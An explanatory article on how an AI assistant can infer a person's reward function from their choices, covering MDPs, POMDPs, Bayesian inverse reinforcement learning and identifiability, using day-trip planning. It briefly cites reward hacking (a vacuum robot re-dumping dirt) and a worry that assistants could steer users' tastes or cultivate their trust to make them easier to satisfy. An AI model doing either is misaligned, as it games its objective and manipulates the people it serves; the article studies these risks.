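# Inferring a person's reward from behaviour and planning an AI assistant's advice

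## The setting: a person decides, an assistant advises

People often want help with a decision before they can say exactly what they want from it. One line of research in artificial intelligence deals with this by treating a person's preferences as an unknown reward function, a formula that scores every outcome. An AI assistant infers the function from what the person does and how they respond to advice, and chooses its next piece of advice based on what it has inferred so far. The research grew out of reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn to act to maximize reward, and takes its models of human choice largely from psychology.

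Someone planning a day in an unfamiliar city will usually know a good plan when they see it, but would struggle to write down how many euros a cathedral is worth to them. De Peuter and Kaski (2022) use day-trip planning as a test problem in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*. The person chooses from 100 sights, each of which has a location, a visiting time and an admission price, and belongs to some of 20 topics. How much the person enjoys a sight depends on how far its topics overlap with their interests, and the value of a plan is a trade-off between total enjoyment and ticket prices. The reward parameters, ω, are a list of numbers that describe the person's topic interests and tolerance of high prices.

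People leave things out when asked to give a formula for what they want. A traveller who asks for "museums, and keep it cheap" might get nine free museums. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example about a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is to keep dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again.

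The assistant sees the list of sights, the current plan, every change the person makes to it, and the person's reply to each suggestion of the form "have you considered the botanical garden?" It can't directly observe ω or the bias parameters, θ, which describe how the person departs from the best choice. For instance, some of the simulated travellers in De Peuter and Kaski's experiments refuse to consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route, so they will turn down a distant garden that they would have loved. Asking people about their biases doesn't help much, since they are mostly unaware of them. The assistant also has no old trips to study, and the person has never planned this one before, so the assistant has to learn everything during a single planning session, which is what "zero-shot" means in the paper's title.

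### The person's side: a Markov decision process

The standard model for a series of decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

On the day trip, a state is the set of sights in the plan. With 100 sights there are 2¹⁰⁰ such sets, about 10³⁰. Each sight has one action, which adds it to the plan or removes it if it is already there. Once a plan runs past twelve hours, only removals are available. Transitions involve no chance, so adding the museum always puts it in the plan, but chance matters in other problems, such as stocking a shop when demand is random. The reward for an action is the resulting change in the plan's value, R_ω(s, a, s′) = f_ω(s′) − f_ω(s), where f_ω(s)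 is the value of plan s to a person with tastes ω.

The Markov assumption is that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, treats this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that affects the future. The set of chosen sights meets this requirement as long as the person's mood doesn't affect what happens next. If people get tired of planning and start accepting anything, the state must also include their tiredness.

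A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. "Add the nearest sight that looks fun until the day is full" is a policy. To compare policies one needs a total score, and the usual choice is the discounted return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose four changes take the plan's value from 0 to 3, 5, 4 and then 6. The rewards are 3, 2, −1 and 2. With γ = 1 they add up to 6, the value of the final plan, because the intermediate values cancel. With γ = 0.9 the return is about 5.4, since later changes count for less. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, point out that discounting by γ amounts to stopping with probability 1 − γ at every step. This interpretation fits a traveller who may lose patience at any moment.

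The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking it now and following a given policy, usually the best one, afterwards. For the best policy,

Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) [R_ω(s, a, s′) + γ max_b Q(s′, b)],

where b runs over the actions available in s′. Say the person has time for two more changes. A castle across town would add 4 points but eat up the afternoon, leaving room for something worth 1. A museum nearby would add 3 and leave room for a gallery worth another 3. With γ = 0.9 the castle has a Q-value of 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9 and the museum 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7, so the museum is the better choice although the castle pays more at once. For any γ below 0.5 the order flips. Someone watching the person pick the castle could therefore put it down to a passion for castles or to short-sightedness.

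De Peuter and Kaski avoid that ambiguity by assumption. Their assistant is given the correct states, actions, transitions and discount factor from the start, along with the family of reward functions that includes the person's. It lacks only the person's specific reward function. The assumption seems harmless for maps and ticket prices, but it is less clear how anyone would find out a stranger's discount factor.

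Value iteration finds the Q-values for small problems. It starts with every state worth zero and applies the equation to all states repeatedly until the values hardly change. Kaelbling and colleagues give the standard guarantee that if no value changed by more than ε in the last round, acting on the result loses at most 2εγ/(1 − γ) in any state. A problem with 10³⁰ plans is too large for this method, so De Peuter and Kaski approximate the traveller's Q-values by searching a limited number of steps ahead.

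### The assistant's side: a hidden part and a belief

The assistant cannot solve the same MDP because it doesn't know the reward. Its problem is more like that of a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike, so the robot can't be sure where it is. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this kind of problem. It adds to an MDP a set of observations and a function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. Since the true state is hidden, the decision-maker works from a belief b, which assigns a probability to every possible state.

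Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four cells, of which only the third, the goal, looks different. A robot starts in one of the other three with equal probability. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. If it does not see the goal after the move, the probabilities for cells 1, 2 and 4 change from a third each to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so two observations that look uninformative have made the robot fairly sure that it is in cell 4, the east end.

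Bayes' rule does the work. In words: the new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability times the probability of the new evidence if the hypothesis were true, rescaled so that everything sums to one. In a POMDP the state may also have moved, so the old belief first passes through the transition function:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

A belief computed this way contains all the information the history provides about the present state, so the decision-maker doesn't need to keep the history. Keeping only the most probable state would not be enough, because it leaves out how uncertain the decision-maker is. A robot that is lost should perhaps stop and read a sign, but its single best guess doesn't indicate that it is lost.

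For the day-trip assistant the plan is in full view and the hidden part is the pair (ω, θ), which stays fixed during the session. The sum over earlier states then drops out. If the assistant suggests a′ and the person does a, the rule becomes

b′(ω, θ) ∝ π̂(a | s, a′; ω, θ) · b(ω, θ).

The factor π̂ is the person model, the assistant's formula for how likely a person with those tastes and biases is to take each action. It commonly uses a softmax choice rule, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its value.

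An example with invented numbers shows what θ is for. The assistant suggests a garden two kilometres from the route, and the person refuses. A history lover would refuse with probability 0.8, a garden lover with probability 0.2, and a garden lover who won't look beyond 500 metres with probability 1. The assistant then suggests a garden close by, and the person accepts. A history lover would accept with probability 0.2, and either kind of garden lover with probability 0.8.

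| Hypothesis | At the start | After refusing the distant garden | After accepting the near one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers history | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Prefers gardens | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Prefers gardens, ignores anything far away | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

The refusal lowers the probability that the person likes gardens from 0.60 to 0.47. An assistant without the third hypothesis would have lowered it from 0.60 to 0.27 and might well have stopped suggesting gardens. The nearby garden improved the plan and helped the assistant tell a dislike of gardens from a dislike of distance. As Kaelbling and colleagues stress, POMDPs don't treat information-gathering actions as a separate category, because nearly every action both changes something and reveals something.

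The assistant's task is harder when the person can't see the whole state or forgets what they saw. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model a user who acts sensibly on a belief built from decaying memories. The assistant has to infer both how unreliable the user's memory is and what the user currently believes. In simulations of a T-shaped maze, where the user must remember an object from the first room to choose the right arm, their method recovered the memory parameter from fewer than 100 observed steps. This estimate can help the assistant choose its advice, since a user with a slight lapse may need only a reminder, while one with severe memory decay needs to be told which way to go. The users were all simulated, and the assistant started with the right form of memory model.

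### Four ways to help

If the assistant wrongly concludes that the person loves castles, the damage depends on what the assistant is free to do.

The assistant can learn the reward first and then take over the planning. The classic version is Abbeel and Ng's (2004) *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, whose algorithm infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations and produces a policy that does nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own reward, even if it never finds that reward exactly. But a first-time visitor is not an expert at planning this trip, and once the assistant stops watching, nobody is there to correct it, so the castles go straight into the finished plan. De Peuter and Kaski add that a separate learning phase doesn't take into account which facts about the person the later decisions will depend on.

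In another arrangement, the assistant acts alongside the person, and both change the same plan. *AssistanceZero* (2025) is a recent example, in which an assistant and a user act in a shared environment towards a common reward that the assistant is initially uncertain about. The assistant could now add an unwanted castle to the plan, and the person would have to use a step to remove it, although the removal would be good evidence about whether the person wants castles.

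Alternatively, the assistant acts by default, and the person can overrule it but incurs a penalty for doing so. Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues study this kind of assistant in *Multi-View Decision Processes*, but in their model the two sides share a known reward and may disagree about how the world works. In the day-trip example, they would agree on how much a castle visit is worth but might disagree about how long the queues will be.

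The last option is for the assistant only to advise, while the person makes every change. This differs from overriding when the person does nothing, because an assistant with default control then adds the castle and an adviser leaves it out. De Peuter and Kaski favour advice because considering a suggestion takes little effort and a bad one is easy to reject. But this protects the person only if they can spot bad advice, and some biases will weaken that ability. Advice is also slow, since a plan with eight stops needs at least eight actions from the person.

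Some systems fall between these. In "shared autonomy" the person gives commands, and the assistant infers a goal from them and does whatever best serves it, even if that isn't what the person commanded. De Peuter and Kaski count this as taking over, which seems right because the person no longer decides what happens.

### From watching to advising

In 1998, Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which is to find the reward function that someone's behaviour optimises. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal and offered three algorithms for picking one. Because there are many such functions, a problem they called degeneracy, they used a heuristic that prefers the reward which best separates the observed policy from worse ones. Their learner only observes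 behaviour. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) described an assistant that infers a person's goal during the task and helps them reach it. The person and the assistant take turns acting, and the goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, comes from a known list but is hidden from the assistant. The assistant substantially reduced people's effort in two game-like environments, and the same framework also predicted folders well. Fern and colleagues also proved that choosing the best help is PSPACE-complete even in a deterministic world, which almost certainly rules out a fast exact method for the general case.

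Fern and colleagues treated the person as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second player, who knows that the assistant is learning and can act to teach it; researchers now call this an assistance game. In both models, the assistant knows from the start everything that determines the person's behaviour except the goal or reward. De Peuter and Kaski (2022) dropped that assumption and left the person's biases unknown as well. Progress on assistance games has been slow. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) reports that they still generally cannot be solved exactly during live interaction, and identifies a special class of games in which a single step is enough to determine what the person wants. The first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games appeared only in 2026, in *Provably Optimal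 Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues.

Three questions matter most for the traveller and the assistant. What can the assistant infer about the traveller's tastes from their choices and refusals, when quite different tastes can produce the same plan? What should it suggest while several sets of tastes are still possible? And how many choices and refusals does it need to see, given that someone planning a single day will probably make a few dozen at most?

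## Preferences as a reward, and how choices reveal it

Before an assistant can infer ω, someone has to define its possible values by writing down a family of reward functions, {R_ω : ω ∈ Ω}, which is one formula with some numbers left blank. De Peuter and Kaski's formula for the day trip has 22 blanks. Twenty record, as yes or no, whether the person likes each topic. The other two, μ and σ, describe the person's tolerance for cost. The total ticket price at which they balk is roughly μ, and σ sets how abruptly they do so.

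The value of a plan s is an enjoyment score times a price score:

f_ω(s) = [Σ_i d_i · interest_i / 720] × [1 − Φ((c(s) − μ) / σ)].

The sum runs over the sights in the plan, d_i is the length of a visit in minutes, and 720 is the number of minutes in the twelve-hour day. Interest_i is the share of a sight's topics that the person likes, so an hour in a museum about history and ships counts as 30 minutes for someone who likes only history. c(s) is the total admission price, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which De Peuter and Kaski cut off at zero, though this makes no practical difference here. The price score is close to 1 for a cheap plan, one half when the total reaches μ, and close to 0 when the total is well above μ. In the simulations μ averages 140, σ is 10 and a ticket costs about 10, so a typical traveller's price score falls to one half at around fourteen tickets.

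Because the two scores multiply, the same sight can be worth adding to one plan and not to another. Suppose μ is 140 and the current plan costs 130, which gives it a price score of 0.84. Its enjoyment score is 0.50, so its value is 0.42. Adding a garden that the person loves, with a 40-minute visit and a ticket price of 10, raises the enjoyment score to 0.56 but lowers the price score to 0.50. The value drops to 0.28, so the reward for adding the garden is −0.14. Adding it to an empty plan would have given a reward of about +0.06. An assistant without the price term could mistake the person's refusal, like the earlier one over distance, for a dislike of gardens.

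The formula leaves out a lot, such as mild interest in a topic or growing tired of museums after visiting two. De Peuter and Kaski note that Ω could in principle contain every possible reward function, but concede that a suitable family may be hard to supply, a difficulty shared by every method of learning rewards. A wider family is less likely to exclude the person's actual reward function, but many more unknowns must then be inferred from the same few dozen choices.

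### When a reward can represent a preference

Some preferences don't fit any reward function. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that one can express every goal as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what has to be true of a person's preferences for this to hold. They start from preferences over histories, meaning finite sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. Four of their conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

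- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if the person prefers A to B, they also prefer a coin flip between A and C to the same coin flip between B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

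Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that these four conditions hold if and only if some utility function u ranks all lotteries by its expected value. The reward at each step can then be defined as the change in utility, u(history so far) − u(history one step earlier). De Peuter and Kaski's reward, the improvement in the plan, has this form. In general, such a reward may depend on everything that has happened, so computing it requires a complete memory, but for the day trip the current plan is enough.

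A Markov reward depends only on the latest transition, and for this Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Put the same experience t in front of two histories, A and B. The strength of the person's preference between them must then change by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends on t alone. With γ(t) = 1, a person who faces an even chance of a wonderful day or a dull one wouldn't care which of the two an hour's queue came before. Bowling and colleagues proved that all five conditions hold if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ such that

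u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

for every transition t and history h. They also formalised the theorem in Lean, a computer proof checker. Subtracting this equation for B from the one for A makes r(t) cancel and leaves γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]. A shared first step can therefore weaken a preference between two continuations, or wipe it out, but it can never reverse it.

Ordinary preferences can break this rule. Suppose a traveller wants one museum and one walk, in either order, and the state records only whether it is morning or afternoon. A museum followed by a walk beats two museums only if the afternoon walk has a higher reward than the afternoon museum, but a walk followed by a museum beats two walks only if the reverse is true, so no reward can express what the traveller wants. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an abstract version of this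 case, with two states and two actions, and another in which a robot on a grid may pick any direction but should always move in that direction.

Abel and colleagues considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each, they proved that some tasks have no Markov reward. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, they found sets that no Markov reward could express. The more the policies in a set differed from each other, the smaller the share of sets that a reward could express. Human tastes aren't random sets of policies, so these results don't show how often the problem would come up with a real traveller. Their polynomial-time algorithm is more useful in practice, because it either constructs a suitable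 reward or reports that none exists. However, it needs a description of the environment, and a task can have a suitable reward in each of two cities but no single reward that works in both.

The usual fix is to add more information to the state. If the state also records how the traveller spent the morning, then "afternoon after a museum" and "afternoon after a walk" are different states with their own rewards, and the contradiction disappears. Bowling and colleagues cite later work by Abel's group that does this with a simple construction. However, the larger state makes the problem larger too, and Abel and colleagues warn that rewards over whole histories are hard to learn because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, a 2024 paper, nevertheless extends reward inference to such rewards.

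A bigger state doesn't help when independence fails, as it does with a hard limit on average spending. Suppose a traveller wants the most enjoyable option whose expected cost is at most 100. Plan A costs 100 and is worth 5 in enjoyment, plan B costs 120 and is worth 8, and plan C is free and worth 1. The traveller picks A over B, because B breaks the limit. But a coin flip between B and C costs 60 on average and is worth 4.5, while a flip between A and C is worth only 3, so the traveller prefers the flip between B and C. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such constrained problems can violate both independence and continuity. Unlike a hard budget, the price score in the day-trip family gives every plan a number and lets enough enjoyment outweigh a high price.

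Attitudes to risk can cause the same trouble. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this with a paradox that Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer a guaranteed one million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. Removing an 89 per cent chance of one million from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so under independence the preference should not change. No utility function's expected value can rank both pairs the way these people do.

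Bowling and colleagues think results like this don't show that people have no reward function, because having a goal is different from pursuing it well. A person could have coherent goals and still choose badly. The division between ω (the person's goals) and θ (how they pursue them) captures this difference. It also protects the reward model from much of the evidence that seems to contradict it, perhaps too much, because an assistant can always attribute a strange choice to θ, and different combinations of ω and θ can predict the same behaviour.

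### From values to choice probabilities

The person model uses a softmax rule because even someone with a clear reward function won't always take the best action. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive the rule from the assumption that deciding takes effort.

In their account the person starts with default probabilities p₀(a), which describe what they would do without any thought, and moves to new probabilities p(a). Thinking narrows down the possibilities. Ortega and Braun assume that the cost of narrowing down depends only on the probability of what remains, that it costs more to arrive at something less probable, and that doing it in two stages costs the same as doing it in one. The probabilities of successive stages multiply while their costs add, and a logarithm is the function that turns products into sums.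 So the cost of arriving at an event of probability p is −(1/β) log p, where β converts information into units of utility. The person then chooses p to maximise expected utility minus the cost of moving away from the default:

Σ_a p(a) U(a) − (1/β) Σ_a p(a) log[p(a) / p₀(a)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The probabilities must add up to one, so a multiplier λ enters, and setting the derivative with respect to p(a) to zero gives

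U(a) − (1/β)(log[p(a) / p₀(a)] + 1) − λ = 0.

Hence log[p(a)/p₀(a)] equals βU(a) plus a constant that is the same for every action. Taking exponentials and rescaling yields the softmax rule:

p(a) = p₀(a) exp(βU(a)) / Σ_b p₀(b) exp(βU(b)).

Suppose a person values a park at 1 and a museum at 0, with even defaults and β = 1. If they always pick the park, they get a utility of 1 minus a penalty of log 2 ≈ 0.69 for certainty, which leaves 0.31. If they flip a coin, there is no penalty and they get 0.50. Under the softmax rule, they pick the park with probability e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.731 and the penalty is 0.11, which leaves 0.62, the most that any probability can give.

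At β = 0 the person doesn't think at all and follows the default, here a coin flip. As β goes to infinity, thinking becomes effortless and they always take the best action. The person picks the park with probability 0.881 at β = 2 and 0.993 at β = 5. Since β describes how the person falls short of the best choice, it belongs to the bias parameters θ. De Peuter and Kaski drew β between 1 and 4 for the choices their simulated travellers made on their own.

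The default can favour some options over others. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) model someone who reviews an assistant's proposed edits. The person's default leans towards rejection, and leans further the more a proposal differs from the current design, because a sweeping change is harder to evaluate. A refusal can then mean that the proposal was poor or that checking it was too much work. This form doesn't follow from the derivation; they chose it because of evidence that people are more attached to the status quo when a change is larger.

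For a series of decisions, U(a) becomes the Q-value of the action. This means assuming, oddly, that the person works out all the long-run consequences without effort, hesitates only over the final choice, and expects to make no mistakes afterwards. De Peuter and Kaski's limited search is somewhat more realistic because it runs on the problem as the person sees it, including their errors.

### Updating on what the person chose

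Given a rule for how values produce choices, Bayes' rule runs it backwards. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ramachandran and Amir with the first Bayesian treatment of IRL, in 2007. After observing choices a₁, …, a_n in states s₁, …, s_n, the assistant's belief is

b(ω | choices) ∝ b(ω) Π_t exp(βQ_ω(s_t, a_t)) / Σ_a exp(βQ_ω(s_t, a)),

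where Q_ω is the Q-value of the best policy under R_ω, and the defaults are even. The probabilities with which the world moves from state to state are the same for every ω, so they cancel. The starting belief b(ω) can be uniform, as in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), or it can include what the designer knows about people. For the day trip, De Peuter and Kaski's assistant starts out giving each topic a 30 per cent chance of interesting the traveller.

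In the park and museum example, an outdoor type values the park at 1 and the museum at 0, an art type values the park at 0 and the museum at 1, β is 1, and the assistant starts with a probability of one half for each type. The outdoor type picks the park with probability 0.731 and the art type with probability 0.269. The ratio of these probabilities is e ≈ 2.718, so each time the person picks the park, the assistant multiplies the odds in favour of the outdoor type by e.

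| Times the person chose the park | Odds for the outdoor type | Probability of the outdoor type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 0.953 |
| 10 | 22,026 to 1 | 0.99995 |

Choosing the museum divides the odds by e again, so one park and one museum leave the assistant where it began.

How fast the assistant learns depends heavily on β. If the person's choices are much noisier, with β = 0.1, ten parks in a row give only as much evidence as one park in the table, and at β = 0 the assistant learns nothing. If the assistant wrongly assumes β = 1 when β is really 0.1, it will be 95 per cent sure after three parks, when it should be 57 per cent sure. Assuming perfect choice is worse still, because the assistant would be certain after the first park, and if the person later chose a museum, neither type could explain both choices.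 The formula also treats choices as independent once the values are fixed, so if someone goes to the park ten Sundays in a row out of habit, the assistant would count ten choices where there was arguably only one.

When the assistant is still unsure of the person's reward, it can choose the policy that is best for the average reward, weighted by its belief. Ramachandran and Amir showed that this policy also minimises the expected loss, as *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, so averaging the returns over ω gives the same number as averaging the rewards first. If we add a sculpture garden worth 0.8 to both types, then after the person chooses one park, the average reward is 0.731 for the park and 0.8 for the sculpture garden. The sculpture garden is therefore the better suggestion, although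 the outdoor type is already more probable. After the person chooses a second park, the park's average rises to 0.881 and it becomes the better suggestion. This rule ignores what the assistant might learn from the person's answer.

Two types are easy to compare, but the day-trip family contains more than a million patterns of topic interests, before counting the price parameters. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant keeps a list of 1,024 weighted candidates, too few to cover them all. The older method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, repeatedly proposes a reward near the current one. It moves there if the new reward is more probable, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the new reward's probability divided by the current one's. In the long run it visits each reward in proportion to its probability. Ramachandran and Amir's version must solve a planning problem for each proposed reward, which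 becomes very slow in large problems.

Bajgar and colleagues get round this by working with Q-values. Finding the Q-values for a given reward takes planning, but the other direction needs only one line:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max_b Q(s′, b)].

The method fits an approximate distribution over Q-values to the observed choices, then uses this equation to derive the distribution over rewards. It is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels, and its tests included two Atari games. Most large-scale uses of IRL, such as route planning in Google Maps, produce only a single best estimate of the reward, without a measure of its uncertainty.

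### Incomplete, missing and changing preferences

All of this assumes that there is a reward to find. Completeness is probably the easiest of the five conditions to doubt. It allows a person to be indifferent between two options, but not to be unable to compare them. Someone who is indifferent between a park and a museum will choose the museum if it offers free coffee, but someone torn between a last visit to an old friend and a once-in-a-lifetime exhibition will still be torn if the exhibition offers it. A reward function gives every option a number, so for any two options, either one scores higher or they tie. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* concludes that accepting the reward hypothesis means giving up goals with incomparable outcomes.

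Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, studied what an assistant will see if it makes such a person choose anyway. Suppose the traveller cares about fresh air, where the park scores 1 and the museum 0, and about learning something, where the scores are reversed. When forced to pick, the traveller weighs the two concerns, but the weights vary from one occasion to the next. If the weight on fresh air averages 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the traveller will pick the park about 69 per cent of the time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an assistant that assumes a single utility will take this person for a noisy chooser, although they are rationally weighing two concerns. The apparent noise is large where the concerns conflict and vanishes when one option is better on both. A softmax rule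 with a single β can't reproduce this pattern, because its error rate depends only on the gap in value.

The two-type assistant handles such a person badly. If they choose the park 60 times and the museum 57 times, the odds for the outdoor type are e³, the same as after three park choices in a row, and the assistant is 95 per cent sure that the person is the outdoor type. Yet choosing by coin flip would explain the record about 280,000 times better than the outdoor type does. The assistant can't reach that conclusion because it only compares the types in its family, and the family doesn't include a person who flips a coin.

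Benavoli and colleagues propose letting the person answer that they can't compare two options, and learning several utilities instead of one. In a demonstration with simulated data, 100 choices among 60 options were enough to recover the shape of two hidden utilities. Most of the reward model's methods still apply. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) supports this approach by proving that rewards with several components can characterise any set of deterministic policies, including sets that a single number can't, though it offers no algorithm for checking its conditions. An assistant has more to learn with several utilities, however, and Benavoli and colleagues expect it to defer to the person more often. For an adviser this seems a small drawback, because it can show the traveller both the park and the museum and leave the choice to them.

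A more radical objection is that there may be no utility function to estimate, nor even a fixed set of them. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) bases this objection on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin was right, no weights between them are correct, and the assistant is estimating something that doesn't exist. A belief over ω can express doubt about which utility function a person has, but not about whether they have one, because its probabilities always add up to one within the family. Spizzirri doesn't think using several utility functions solves this, because the system must still choose one action. To do that it needs a hidden weighting, an arbitrary pick, or a human decision every time, which doesn't scale. Asking people how they want their conflicts resolved doesn't help either, because their views about that also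 conflict.

Defenders of the reward model have good answers for the day trip. The system is meant to leave every decision to the traveller. People weigh gardens against ticket prices whenever they stand at a ticket desk, and a clash between liberty and equality doesn't show that they can't. Spizzirri grants that a fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool under outside monitoring. A designer can also add the coin-flipper to the family so that the assistant can detect when none of its rewards fit, though this wouldn't tell it what to advise. These answers get weaker as the stakes rise. Someone deciding whether to move home to look after a parent may well have no exchange rate between duty and career, in which case any rate an assistant inferred from their choices would be wrong.

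Preferences may also change, sometimes because of the assistant. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the MDP so that the person's reward parameters can shift as events unfold and the AI's actions can influence them. The formalism can handle such changes, because the assistant can track a drifting ω much as the lost robot tracks its position in the corridor. But the same trip can now be a success by the traveller's tastes in the morning and a failure by their tastes at night, so it is unclear which ω the assistant should serve. If it goes by the later one, it can do well by steering the traveller towards tastes that are easy to satisfy. The 2024 paper shows that existing alignment techniques may systematically encourage questionable influence of this kind. Spizzirri has a related worry about consent, that people may come to approve an assistant's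 suggestions out of a trust that the assistant cultivated because trusting users are easier to help.

De Peuter and Kaski hold ω fixed for the session, which is reasonable for an hour of planning. Some apparent changes of taste don't require a new ω. If the third museum of the day is duller than the first, a better formula for f_ω could include that as a feature of the plan. Regularly updating ω from new choices would deal with slow drift, though Spizzirri objects that the assistant still works towards a fixed target between updates. The problem is harder for an assistant that advises the same person for years, because its past advice will have helped form the tastes it is inferring. More data about those tastes won't settle whether the person's earlier self would have agreed to them.

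## Why behaviour alone does not settle the reward

An assistant couldn't work out a traveller's reward function even if it learned from watching them exactly how often they take each action in every situation. Many reward functions predict the same behaviour, even if the traveller plans perfectly. If the traveller can also make mistakes, the same choice could be explained by a taste or by a mistake. The first ambiguity does little harm as long as the assistant plans in the setting where it watched the traveller. Mixing up tastes and mistakes is more dangerous, because it can lead the assistant to aim for the opposite of what the traveller wants.

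### Different rewards, same choices

The simplest example is a reward function that gives zero for everything. Every policy is then optimal, so any behaviour by a perfect planner, such as touring nine free museums, is consistent with this reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten also doesn't change which policies are optimal.

Noisy choices reveal more about a person's reward. Under the softmax rule with even defaults, someone with zero reward would pick each option half the time, so a person who picks the park 73 per cent of the time must have some other reward. How often they pick the museum also shows how far apart the two options are in value, but only if the assistant knows β. A gap of 1 with β = 2 produces the same choices as a gap of 2 with β = 1, so without knowing β the assistant can't tell a weaker preference from more careless choosing.

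Another change, potential shaping, is harder to spot. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, with zero for states where the process ends, and define a new reward

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The extra terms cancel along any path, because the amount added on arriving in a state is subtracted on leaving it. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every path from the starting state s₀. In the earlier choice between a castle (4 points, then 1) and a museum (3 points, then 3) with γ = 0.9, suppose Φ is 2 in the state after the castle and zero elsewhere. The reward for the castle becomes 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.8, and the reward for the stop after it becomes 1 − 2 = −1. The castle's Q-value is 5.8 − 0.9 = 4.9, as before. In general, shaping lowers every Q-value in state s by Φ(s). Since this amount is the same for all actions in that state, even a softmax chooser behaves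 as before.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward would go unnoticed even with unlimited data. An assistant that sees all the optimal actions of a perfect planner will miss any change that keeps those actions the same in every state. If it sees only where the planner goes, it learns even less. When a traveller never visits the harbour, for example, it learns only that the harbour isn't attractive enough to draw them there. With a softmax chooser whose β is known, only potential shaping and "S′-redistribution" remain hidden. S′-redistribution changes how the reward depends on an action's outcome but keeps the action's average reward the same.

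Redistributing a person's reward across outcomes can leave their behaviour unchanged until the odds of those outcomes change. Suppose a bay is clear on half the days in summer and foggy on the other half. One traveller loves the view, so a boat trip is worth 4 to them on a clear day and 0 in fog. Another just likes boats and gets 2 either way. Both expect 2 from the trip, so they will book it equally often all summer. In autumn, with fog on nine days out of ten, the trip is worth 0.4 on average to the first traveller and still 2 to the second. If the alternative is a café worth 1 to each of them, the assistant should now recommend the café to the first traveller and the boat to the second.

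Some actions may have different consequences in a new environment than in the old one. Skalse and colleagues proved that, whatever expected rewards we assign to those actions in the new environment, some reward function has exactly those expected rewards there and still fits everything the person did in the old environment. The result depends on letting rewards vary with an action's outcome, as the view lover's reward does.

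Potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment if the discount factor stays the same. Rescaling a reward function is harmless when the assistant plans with that function alone. But when the assistant averages over several candidate functions, multiplying one by ten makes it count ten times as much. The zero reward is useless in any environment because it gives the assistant no reason to suggest one thing over another.

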